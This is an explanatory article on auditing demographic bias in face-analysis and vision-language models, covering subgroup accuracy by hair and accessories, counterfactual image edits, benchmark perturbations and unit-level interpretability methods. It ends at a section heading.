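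Developers usually respond to lower accuracy for women by collecting more photographs of women. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead, which also avoids collecting more personal data from a group the model already works poorly for.

The same researchers had CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, choose among descriptions of each person's gender. It made the fewest errors for people whose hair fitted the stereotype for their pronouns, such as short hair for "he/him/his", and it frequently misgendered men with long hair.

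One face-parsing model, which labels each pixel as skin, hair, mouth and so on, did worse on older people. Much of the gap came from people with grey or white facial hair, but an auditor with only age labels might have blamed wrinkles.

FACET directly compares hair type and skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that draws a box around each person. The table shows the share of people for whom the detector's box and an annotator's box overlapped by at least 75%. "Lighter" means the three lightest tones on a ten-point scale, and "darker" means the three darkest.

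| Hair type | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadlocks | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Bald | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Coily | 87.3% | 80.9% |
| Curly | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Wavy | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| Straight | 84.8% | 85.6% |

Skin tone makes almost no difference to the score among people with straight, wavy or curly hair, but the gap between skin tones is wide among people who have dreadlocks or coily hair, or who are bald. Most of the weakness may therefore affect darker-skinned people with particular kinds of hair. Scores broken down only by skin tone would make it look like a moderate weakness for all darker-skinned people.

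At a required overlap of only 50%, the detector found 97.9% of lighter-skinned and 98.1% of darker-skinned people with dreadlocks, so the nine-point gap comes from how precisely it placed the box. The dreadlocks figures are uncertain because so few people have them. If there were 100 people in each skin-tone group, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 17 points.

### The worst of many small groups

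Aslam and colleagues trained gender classifiers, grouped the test images by combinations of demographic and visual attributes, and reported the accuracy for the lowest-scoring group. That group fell furthest below overall accuracy on the UTKFace dataset, where a classifier using ResNet-50, a common design, was right on 92.34% of all faces but only 65.91% of those in the group.

UTKFace has labels for age, gender and ethnicity but none for accessories, so the researchers measured that gap after sorting the images by brightness and sharpness instead, each divided into low, medium and high. A group might be people of one ethnicity and age range in bright, slightly blurred photographs. The paper does not name the group that scored 65.91%.

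The paper doesn't give the group's size either, but it may be 44 images, since getting 29 of 44 right produces the score of 65.91%. Apart from multiples of 44, no group with fewer than about 380 images can produce this percentage. Other scores in the paper suggest groups of similar size. After the researchers applied remedies, the worst scores on UTKFace included 70.45% and 72.73%, which match 31 and 32 right out of 44, and 74.19%, which matches 23 out of 31.

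If the worst group does have 44 images, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 51% to 78%. Even the upper end is 14 points below the overall score, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the researchers picked this group because it had the lowest score, and the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. If a model's true accuracy were 85% on each of 100 groups of 44 images, the worst group would typically score about 71%, and an auditor would report a weakness that doesn't exist. Auditors can avoid this error by using half the images to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy, though this makes small groups even smaller.

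The same uncertainty affects attempts to repair the classifiers. On UTKFace with ResNet-50, Aslam and colleagues narrowed the gap most with Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest error. The gap fell from 26.43 to 16.68 points. About 3 points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy, from 92.34% to 89.41%. The rest came from a rise in the worst score, from 65.91% to 72.73%, which would be three more correct answers if both scores are for the same 44 images. The researchers also trained each classifier with only one random seed, and another run could easily have changed three answers.

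The accessory results all come from CelebA, where the gaps are smaller. ResNet-50's lowest accuracy on any combination of attributes was 91.43%, which is consistent with 32 correct answers out of 35, compared with 98.94% overall. Among single attributes, ResNet-50 did worst on blur, at 89.31%, and the second classifier, a transformer called ViT-B/16, did worst on eyeglasses, at 92.8%.

The combined analysis of ResNet-50 must leave out some blurry images. The model is right on 89.31% of blurry images overall, so at least one group of them must score 89.31% or lower, yet the worst combination scored 91.43%. Either the missing images were in groups below the minimum size, or the researchers didn't combine blur with the other attributes. An auditor who looked only at the combinations would have missed the model's biggest weakness.

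The eyeglasses figure also doesn't show who is affected. The classifier predicts gender, and only 21% of the people who wear eyeglasses in CelebA are women. It was wrong about 7.2% of wearers. If it treats glasses as a sign of a man, most of the people it misclassified would be women. It would have misclassified about a third of women with glasses if all the errors were on women, compared with 7% if the errors were spread evenly. Aslam and colleagues calculated separate error rates that would show how the errors were distributed, but published only the accuracy.

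The study's general scheme combines race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories in a single group, but none of the three test sets has labels for all five. FairFace and UTKFace label race but not accessories, and CelebA labels accessories but not race, so the study never measures whether glasses cause more errors for one race than another.

### Why errors gather where they do

An attribute may be associated with more or fewer errors without causing the difference, as the necktie result shows most clearly. FaceNet missed half as many matches when people wore a tie, but the software crops each photograph to the face before matching, so the tie itself is unlikely to have helped. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that people in ties often appear in posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. They doubt this explanation because the control groups' results agreed so closely, but those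 groups only test the effect of set size, so lighting and pose could still account for the entire difference.

One label can also cover features that affect a model in opposite ways. RetinaFace, a model that finds faces in pictures, did worse for people who use "he/him/his", and Xiang and colleagues found that a lack of visible hair contributed to the gap. In the images they examined, men without visible hair were often bald, which made the face harder to find, while women without visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left a clear outline around the face, which made it easier. A single score for everyone with "no visible hair" would have averaged these two effects.

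Detailed labels let an auditor rule out some other explanations for a difference in accuracy between groups. Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that the detectors' accuracy also depended on pose, contact with other people and how much of the body was visible. When they kept only the images in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN showed no significant difference between skin tones. This method works only for annotated features, and each restriction leaves fewer images, which can make a real difference harder to detect.

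Annotators' categories can also be too broad, as in the earlier example of dark frames. FACET has one eyewear label that includes both reading glasses and sunglasses. A model could perform well on one and badly on the other, and its eyewear score would fall between the two.

People who wear hats in a test set also differ from the rest in where and how they were photographed, so even perfect hat labels would not remove the problem that Goyal and colleagues demonstrated with red and green bars.

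## Experiments that change one attribute at a time

An auditor can separate the effect of an accessory from the effects of everything that tends to go with it by editing a photograph. The auditor takes a photograph of a woman without glasses, makes a copy in which she wears them, and runs the smile classifier on both. If her face, expression, lighting and background are identical in both and the score rises, the glasses must be responsible. Researchers call the two images a counterfactual pair, because the second shows how the photograph would have looked with glasses.

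The auditor doesn't need to know whether the woman in the photo is smiling, since glasses shouldn't change the answer either way. But this reasoning holds only if the glasses are the only difference between the two photos. Changing just one attribute is the main difficulty in all the experiments below.

### How a generator makes the second picture

Most of these experiments use an image generator. The early ones used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the other network tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. After training, similar codes produce similar faces. Denton and colleagues trained such a network on CelebA, with codes of 128 numbers, and edited faces as follows:

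1. **Encode.** A further network, the encoder, learns to work backwards from a picture to the code that would produce it.
2. **Find a direction.** The researchers encode 800 photographs that have the attribute and 800 that lack it, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes. The attribute's direction, d, is perpendicular to the boundary between them.
3. **Move and decode.** They add a multiple of d to a face's code z and generate a picture from z + λd. A positive λ adds the attribute, and a negative λ removes it.
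4. **Compare.** They calculate feature reliance from the classifier's scores for the original and edited faces.

Encoders and generators don't reproduce a photograph exactly. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma therefore compare the edited face with an unedited reconstruction made by the same encoder and generator. Comparing the edited face with the original photograph would count flaws in the reconstruction as effects of the edit.

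In Denton and colleagues' experiment, the smile score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved along each direction, and the effects were larger for faces that started near the threshold. The classifier's error rates on real photographs fit the finding that make-up raises the score. It reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling people with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it, and it missed 4.1% of smiles on people with heavy make-up and 9.8% on those without it. Accuracy was almost the same for the two groups, at 90.2% with heavy make-up and 88.7% without.

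The edited faces and the real photographs therefore point to the same bias. They aren't fully independent evidence, because the generator was also trained on CelebA, where people with heavy make-up tend to have long hair and no beard.

### Edits that change too much

These correlations affect the edits. If most photographs with heavy make-up show long hair, the direction that separates these photographs from the rest points partly towards long hair. Denton and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by balancing the smile and gender labels when they computed each direction, but did not eliminate it.

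An edit that adds glasses might similarly make a face look older. The measured change in the score would then be

measured change = effect of glasses + (effect of each extra year of apparent age) × (years added)

Suppose a classifier ignores glasses but lowers the smile score by 0.01 for each year of apparent age. If the edit that adds glasses also makes women look five years older and men one year older, the auditor will measure an effect of −0.05 for women and −0.01 for men. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the classifier penalizes glasses, and does so more for women.

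Denton and colleagues proposed asking people whether they see any other attribute change between the two pictures, but left this for later work.

Some side effects of an edit are appropriate. Dash and colleagues argue that an edit that makes someone older should be able to turn their hair grey, because ageing causes grey hair. They specify such relations in advance, in a diagram of which attributes affect which. Adding an accessory, such as glasses, shouldn't change anything else about a face.

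### Skin tone without a generator

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, to test whether skin tone itself caused the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru had found. They did not use generators, and pointed out that the available ones had been trained on unrepresentative celebrity photographs and could not change one attribute alone.

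Researchers collected 1,204 portraits of parliamentarians to approximate the original benchmark and used them to test IBM's gender classifier as it stood in August 2018. The classifier was correct for 82.5% of darker-skinned women, 98.5% of lighter-skinned women and over 99% of men.

To change skin tone, the researchers separated each pixel's brightness from its colour. Nearly all the variation in skin tone between the portraits was in brightness. In one method, they found the most common brightness among a face's skin pixels and shifted the picture's brightness by a fixed amount. In a second, called optimal transport, they adjusted the skin pixels so that their whole range of brightness matched that of another person's face. Optimal transport produced more natural-looking results but was slow, so they used only ten target faces.

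Lightening the portraits of darker-skinned women changed most scores very little. With the first method, 86.6% of scores moved by no more than 0.1, and with the second, 76.6% did. Lightening corrected the classification of only 5 of the 212 women with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the portraits of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

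"Minimal" is a little strong. The classifier had been wrong about roughly 35 of the 212 women, and the more realistic edit corrected 9 of those errors, or about a quarter. It also lowered the average "male" score by a small but statistically significant amount. But the count of 9 leaves out any women the classifier got wrong only after lightening. Even if there were none, correcting 9 errors would close only about 4 points of a 16-point gap, so something else must explain most of the gap.

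*Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier, with similar results. Lightening the skin corrected the classification of 8 or 10 of 177 darker-skinned women, depending on the method. Muthukumar called this "initial evidence" and acknowledged that the edits could change the apparent lighting and did not account for how skin tone varies across a face. The face detector used to prepare the pictures had already failed on 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned women, so the comparison left out many of the people for whom the software worked worst.

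#### Hair length as another suspect

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. They labeled every woman's hair and found that IBM's classifier had the following accuracy:

| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

The researchers counted 72% of the darker-skinned women as short-haired, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. Hair length might therefore explain part of the accuracy gap, although accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women even among people with similar hair.

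The researchers couldn't change a hairstyle convincingly, so they cropped the hair out and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. One classifier was right for 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Because a gap remained, they concluded that hair length was not the cause. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair. It doesn't show that IBM's classifier didn't use hair, because the cropped pictures went to different classifiers, and a model trained on pictures that include hair may well rely on it.

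### Synthetic faces with human ratings

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) set out to vary hair length as well as skin tone. They used StyleGAN2, a more realistic face generator, and had people rate 5,000 of its faces to find a direction for each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers fixed this by removing any part of the hair-length direction that pointed along the directions for the other attributes.

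They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. The faces in each set varied in skin tone (lighter or darker), hair length (shorter or longer) and gender appearance (more masculine or more feminine), while everything else was supposed to stay the same.

Balakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the edits had worked by having five people rate every picture for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the correct label was "man". This took 520,000 ratings, including those for the first 5,000 faces, and cost about $6,000 at 1.2 cents per rating. The researchers removed fake-looking and ambiguous faces, as well as children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures.

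Two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, both made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women when tested on photographs of parliamentarians. On synthetic faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair.

To separate the attributes further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

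where each x records whether a face has one attribute, such as short hair or a beard, and each β estimates that attribute's effect with the others held constant. Gender, facial hair, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while skin tone had a negligible one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a correlation between hair length and skin tone in the parliamentary photographs, which they say include almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues had counted 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, so the two teams must have defined short hair very differently. Still, both found shorter hair more common among the darker-skinned women.

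The two explanations lead to different fixes. An engineer who attributes the errors to skin tone would add photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children.

#### What the ratings can and cannot fix

Human ratings measure many of the unwanted changes, so the regression can account for them, but they did not remove the problem entirely. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the researchers think this is why long hair did not seem to cause errors for men.

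A more serious side effect is that the generator tended to add earrings when it changed a darker-skinned man into a woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, which didn't cover earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do better on these faces than on darker-skinned women without earrings, which could hide a real weakness. The finding that skin tone hardly matters is therefore less secure than the finding about short hair.

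The generator was also trained mostly on white people's faces, and the researchers say they have no way to tell which kinds of face it cannot produce. Darkening the skin of a generated face may leave it with features more typical of white people, and Muthukumar and colleagues suspected that differences in facial structure caused some of the errors.

Both teams included researchers at companies whose products earlier audits had criticized, IBM in one case and Amazon in the other. Their results don't contradict those audits, which reported how often the products misclassified darker-skinned women. The experiments tested why such errors happen, and the errors affect the same people even if hair or facial structure causes them.

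### Control edits

Editing a picture can change a classifier's answer just because the picture is different. An auditor can estimate how much of this to expect by making edits that shouldn't matter and comparing the results.

Dash and colleagues tested a classifier trained to predict whether CelebA's annotators had labeled a face "attractive". They measured bias as the share of faces whose prediction changed from "not attractive" to "attractive" after an edit, minus the share whose prediction changed the other way. For comparison, they flipped the pictures horizontally or brightened them.

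| Edit | Labels that changed | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 7.3% | −0.009 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |

Brightening the picture changed slightly more labels than adding black hair and pale skin did, but its changes went equally in both directions. About 94% of the changes from adding black hair and pale skin were towards "attractive". An auditor who only counted changed labels would have missed this difference.

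Flipping or brightening a picture doesn't involve the generator, however, so neither edit can be used to check for the generator's side effects. Edits to bangs and hair colour are better controls because the same generator produced them. Adding pale skin to a change of hair colour raised the bias by about 0.14 for black hair and 0.12 for brown, so generated edits in general probably don't cause the effect. The pale-skin edit could still have side effects of its own, such as adding make-up.

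Dash and colleagues also tested the edits on people, who could not tell the edited faces from the unedited reconstructions. This shows that the edits looked realistic, but an edit that unintentionally adds glasses and five years of age can look realistic too. The ratings that Balakrishnan and colleagues collected for each attribute are a stricter check because they can reveal such unintended changes.

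### Editors that follow written instructions

Newer image editors don't need attribute directions. Most are diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text instruction such as "add round glasses". They handle far more accessories than the early generators, and their results look better.

Text-guided face editors still make changes nobody asked for. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of them, including Nano Banana and Qwen-Edit, on 1,066 celebrity photographs. The test covered 169 attributes of hair, hats, glasses and pose, with four instructions in a row for each photograph. Most editors carried out the hair and accessory instructions well, but on average they made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, most often to hair, such as changing its colour along with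 its style.

This rate may be higher than an auditor would see with only one edit per photograph, since each edit after the first was made to an already altered picture. But the researchers tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so they would not have counted a change in expression, make-up or apparent age.

All six editors made more unrequested changes to the faces of men, especially darker-skinned men, and to those of older people. The edit in the earlier example, which aged women more than men, had the same problem. An auditor who used such an editor to add glasses could conclude that a classifier treats glasses differently on older people when the editor's unrequested changes caused the difference. It is uncertain how much more the editors changed older people's faces, because one of the two photograph collections included only eight older people, although the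 other had 116.

Realism and control still conflict, even with better technology. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that one diffusion method added unconvincing facial hair to women when instructed to add it. The paper's own method avoids such pictures by following the correlations in CelebA. When it makes a face more "male", it removes make-up but keeps long hair, because some men in CelebA have long hair. An auditor therefore gets either an odd picture or a realistic one with several attributes changed, and the problem is worst for combinations of attributes that are rare in photographs.

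Researchers still rely on people to find bad edits. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a diffusion editor to change women into men and men into women in two collections of face images. Annotators then checked each pair of original and edited images for sex, blond hair, grey hair and smiling, and removed pairs in which the wrong attributes had changed. The remaining pairs can still differ in ways the annotators didn't check.

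#### Changing the group and keeping the accessories

An auditor can also leave the accessories alone and change the person's apparent race or gender. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 photographs of people at work. It used Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders, with the same clothes, pose and background.

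The researchers tested five vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. They included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. In one test, the researchers showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the pictures, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same picture both times.

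The models tended to choose the male versions when asked about income and the female versions when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Black women often lost the income comparisons to every other group.

In a check, 97.9% of the edited faces showed the intended race and gender. The editing instructions allowed small changes to hairstyle or accessories where a face would otherwise look implausible, so part of the gender effect could come from longer hair or added earrings. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their other tests with different editors and found similar patterns, so a quirk of one editor is an unlikely explanation. But using several editors wouldn't reveal the problem if they all lengthen women's hair.

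### Real photographs as a check

Photographing the same person with and without an item, such as glasses, is the most direct way to address doubts about edited images. It doesn't use an image generator, which might also make the face look older when it adds the glasses. Denton and colleagues cite an earlier study of a gender classifier that used hand-picked photographs of the same person with different hair lengths and expressions.

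Photographs of the same person taken on different days can still differ in lighting, pose and expression. An auditor can avoid most of this by taking both pictures in one sitting, but this requires recruiting people from every group. Glasses, hats and headscarves are easy to add for a photograph, but long hair and beards are not. Even a small set of real pairs can show whether results from edited images are believable. If glasses added by editing lower a score by 0.05 and real glasses don't change it, the editing probably caused the drop.

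When real pairs aren't available, auditors can choose existing photographs so that the groups match on the attribute. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023) reports that face matching is less accurate for women, but that the gap largely disappears when the test photographs are balanced for how much hair covers the face. The result held for two matching models, and for both white and African-American faces. It agrees with Xiang and colleagues' later finding that hairstyle contributes to lower accuracy for women. Balancing photographs controls only for the attributes researchers choose, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a pair that differs only in the attribute being tested, but it avoids the unintended changes an image generator can make.

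### Disturbing the benchmarks themselves

All these experiments edit the person. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) leaves the people unchanged and edits everything around them, to test whether existing tests of gender bias measure reactions to gender or to the rest of the picture. It uses four collections of real photographs with gender labels: FACET and MIAP, which appeared in the previous section; COCO-gender, which contains everyday scenes; and PHASE, which contains captioned photographs from the web.

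The researchers first tested whether a person's surroundings could be used to predict their gender. A classifier given only a list of the detected objects was correct for 71% to 81% of people, depending on the collection, compared with 50% by chance. When the person was blacked out and only the background remained, accuracy was 58% to 66%. Lighting barely helped predict gender in any collection except PHASE.

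They then made small changes to the photographs, such as blacking out 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background. They avoided image generators because these have their own biases and tend to alter several things at once. Even for the most heavily altered photographs, people agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time.

#### Large percentages from small gaps

For vision-language models that answer in words, the researchers asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score is

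gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

and the relative change after an edit is

Δ = 100 × |original gap − new gap| / |original gap|

The largest change from slight blurring was 175%. The table gives the gaps behind this and some other figures, in percentage points. A negative gap means the model's answer was "yes" more often for women.

| Model and benchmark | Edit | Original gap | New gap | Δ |
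|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Slight blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Slight blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Slight blur | 3.82 | 4.92 | 29% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 10% of objects hidden | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | 10% of objects hidden | −3.69 | −3.22 | 13% |

The 175% change is only 1.6 percentage points because the original gap was less than one point. The last two rows changed by nearly the same number of points, but one change is 49% and the other is 13%. Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the original gap was below half a point, which removes only the most extreme percentages.

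The shift for mPLUG-Owl3 is small but probably real. Stronger blurring gave gaps of −2.54 and −2.57, almost the same as the gap with slight blurring, and random variation is unlikely to produce three results this similar.

For CLIP and related models, the researchers searched the photographs for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and counted how many of the top 1,000 results showed each gender. Their score is the natural logarithm of the more common gender's share divided by one half, so equal numbers give zero. Slight blurring caused the largest change, 43%, in one version of CLIP on PHASE. The average score rose from 0.180 to 0.250, or 38%; the published 43% is probably an average of the changes in five separate runs. In a single search, these scores would mean the more common gender made up about 60% of the results before blurring and 64% after. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the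 CLIP scores by at most 22%.

#### What the shifts mean

Changes in brightness served as a control, since lighting is only weakly related to gender in three of the four collections. They usually shifted the scores by less than 10%, which suggests that the models were not reacting to just any alteration. However, a black rectangle or a blurred background is a more conspicuous change than a slightly brighter picture.

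Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect the surroundings "rather than actual gender bias". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the scores depend on both. Blurring the backgrounds in COCO-gender nearly tripled the gap in mPLUG-Owl3's answers, but it should have reduced the gap if the backgrounds had created it. On FACET, slight blurring narrowed the same model's gap from −0.72 to −0.26 points, while strong blurring widened it to −1.10. Because Δ doesn't record the direction of a change, all three changes count as instability.

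The shifts are large enough to change which model looks fairest. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the ranked models to the second most biased when the researchers hid some of the objects. All the models that answered in words had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier.

The researchers doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such correlations, because nobody can annotate and balance every background and colour. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average Δ. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also suggest a combined score,

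β = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

where α sets how heavily to penalize instability. With α = 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the formula favours the second model, against the researchers' own judgment. It favours the first only if α is greater than 2.

Δ also makes models that start with a small gap look worse. A model whose gap grows from 0.5 to 1 point has a Δ of 100%, while one whose gap grows from 4 to 5 points has a Δ of 25%. Yet the second model is more biased both before and after the change, and its gap grew by twice as much. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing the original and new gaps in percentage points next to Δ, including in tests that add or remove an accessory.

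## Looking inside a model for the features it uses

The experiments in the previous section all start with an attribute that somebody chose. An auditor who edits glasses into a photograph will learn how a model reacts to glasses, but won't find out that it also reacts to shirt collars. An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead record how its units respond to many pictures, work out what each unit responds to, and list those features for testing. This requires a copy of the model, but a company that sells a classifier as an online service normally returns only labels and scores.

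### Matching units to concepts

Bau and colleagues found the airplane detector described earlier with a method called Network Dissection, which compares two maps of each picture. One map marks where a unit responds most strongly, meaning the top 1% of its responses across all positions in all the test pictures. A separate program produces the other map by marking the pixels that belong to a concept, such as "airplane" or "snow". The score for the match is

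overlap = (area marked in both maps) / (area marked in at least one map)

over the whole set of pictures. The researchers calculated it for 1,825 concepts, named each unit after the concept with the highest overlap, and discarded matches below 4%.

If the unit and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, a 4% overlap means they share only about 77. The airplane unit scored 9%. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the original work gave no reason for such a low threshold, and that even its best examples reached only 30%. The scores are low partly because a unit's map always covers 1% of the total area. If a concept covers only 0.1%, the overlap can't exceed 10% even when the unit responds to every instance. Small objects such as glasses and earrings may therefore score low however good the detector is. A unit's accuracy on new pictures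 is a better guide, and the airplane unit did well on that test.

Freiesleben's other figures are harder to explain away. In the network whose units matched concepts best, only a small fraction of units reached 4% for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts matched no unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

### A dictionary of facial features

A list of concepts made for scenes is of little use for faces. The overlap score is also hard to apply to faces, because lipstick, a smile and a mouth all occupy the same pixels, and a person's age has no location. *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas, 2022) adapts the method to deal with both problems.

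They first assembled a Face Dictionary, a collection of sample pictures for 50 concepts drawn from three public datasets. Twelve of the concepts describe the whole face: two genders, four age bands, four ethnic groups and two skin tones. The other 38 are local, including parts of the face, muscle movements, and attributes such as eyeglasses, lipstick, a goatee or bushy eyebrows. A program estimated where the local concepts lie on each face. Eyeglasses are the only accessory, and the dictionary has no hats, headscarves, earrings or hairstyles.

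The method pairs units with concepts in three stages:

1. **Whole-face concepts.** The auditor runs all the pictures for one category, such as gender, through the model and ranks them by the unit's strongest response, with 1 for the weakest. Each picture's score is its rank multiplied by the response. Dividing each group's average score by the sum of the averages gives that group's share. With two groups, a share above 0.55 means that the unit leans towards that group. With four groups, the cutoff is 0.30.
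2. **Regions.** The auditor calculates the unit's overlap with every local concept, as in Network Dissection, and assigns the unit to the region that contains the best match: eyes, cheeks, nose, mouth or chin.
3. **Local concepts.** Within that region, the auditor scores each concept as in stage 1, multiplies the score by the overlap, and again converts the results to shares. The unit matches every concept whose share is more than 1.5 times the average, so it can match several.

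The last stage can change how a unit is labeled. One unit in a gender classifier overlapped most with "5 o'clock shadow", at 19%, compared with 11% for "rosy cheeks". An auditor who used only the overlap would have labeled it a stubble detector, but its share was higher for rosy cheeks, at 0.23 versus 0.19 for 5 o'clock shadow.

Teotia and colleagues applied the method to six models, including a smile classifier trained on 6,000 CelebA pictures. Most of its units were associated more with one gender, and most with "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", which are more common on women's faces. This surprised the researchers, who checked the training pictures and found that 60% of the smiling people were women, an imbalance they hadn't been looking for.

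The result doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender. A share of 0.55 requires an average score only 22% higher for one gender than for the other. A unit that detects smiles would also score higher on average for women if the women in the dictionary's pictures smile more often than the men.

#### A planted bias towards glasses

Teotia and colleagues trained six gender classifiers to test whether the method finds a bias known to be in the training data. In the balanced training set, half of the men and half of the women wore eyeglasses. In the most extreme set, all of the men and none of the women did. The other four sets fell in between.

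The classifier trained on the most extreme set had more than three times as many eyeglasses units as the one trained on the balanced set. The four classifiers in between had about as many as the balanced one, although the number of units assigned to the eye region rose steadily with the bias. An auditor who counted eyeglasses units would therefore have noticed only the extreme case. This is a serious weakness because imperfect correlations can matter too, as when Goyal and colleagues' gender classifier learned to use glasses from a strong but imperfect correlation.

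#### The dictionary as a test set

The Face Dictionary is a test set for features instead of labels. Its pictures show which concepts are present, so an auditor can check whether a unit responds to faces with glasses and not to those without. The pictures don't depend on the model's task, so Teotia and colleagues used the same ones for models that estimate age, gender and beauty, detect smiles or recognise people.

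However, the dictionary's pictures of local concepts are separate from its pictures of age, gender and ethnic groups. An auditor can count the units that match both "eyeglasses" and "over 60", but can't measure how often a glasses unit misses the glasses of people over 60, because that would require pictures labeled for both.

The dictionary also leaves some units unexplained. In most of the models, 70% to 80% of the units in the later layers matched at least one concept, compared with 50% to 60% for the original method. The share was lower for the beauty model and one of the face recognition models. Some of the unmatched units may respond to hats or hairstyles, but the dictionary can't show whether they do.

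### Heat maps of the face

FaceX, the method of Sarridis and colleagues, analyzes parts of the face instead of units. It divides each picture into 19 regions, including hair, skin, lips, hats, eyeglasses, earrings and necklaces. An existing technique, Grad-CAM, produces a heat map of the places that contributed most to the model's answer. FaceX calculates the average heat per pixel in each region, averages this over all the pictures that contain the region, and ranks the regions. It also displays the small patches with the most heat, because a high rank for "lips" could come from their shape or from lipstick.

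The researchers deliberately created the lipstick shortcut mentioned earlier by training a gender classifier on CelebA pictures in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick. FaceX ranked the lips first for this classifier. Two classifiers trained without this selection gave a more useful result. Lips also ranked first for the one trained on CelebA, but only 13th for the one trained on FairFace. This fits the strong correlation between lipstick and gender in CelebA.

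FaceX did less well with glasses. When the researchers planted the same correlation between gender and eyeglasses, the eyeglasses region ranked sixth, while the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest. The researchers suspect that the classifier had too few training pictures to learn the cue well. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, so some of the highlighting for the frames may have fallen on neighbouring regions. When the researchers planted two attributes at once, both ranked in the top three in only 4 of 12 experiments, possibly because the classifier needed only one cue to answer correctly.

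The rankings for hair are also suspicious. Hair came 18th for the ordinary CelebA classifier and 16th for the FairFace one, yet Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length affected the errors of gender classifiers trained on the same two datasets. Averaging over pixels may explain the conflict. Hair covers a large area, so if the model uses only the part beside the neck, the remaining pixels lower the average. A low rank for a region is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to drop that feature from the list.

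Heat maps can still suggest new tests. *Canonical Saliency Maps* found that a gender classifier trained on CelebA depended most on the corners of the eyes, which prompted its eye make-up comparison.

### Concepts found from a model's mistakes

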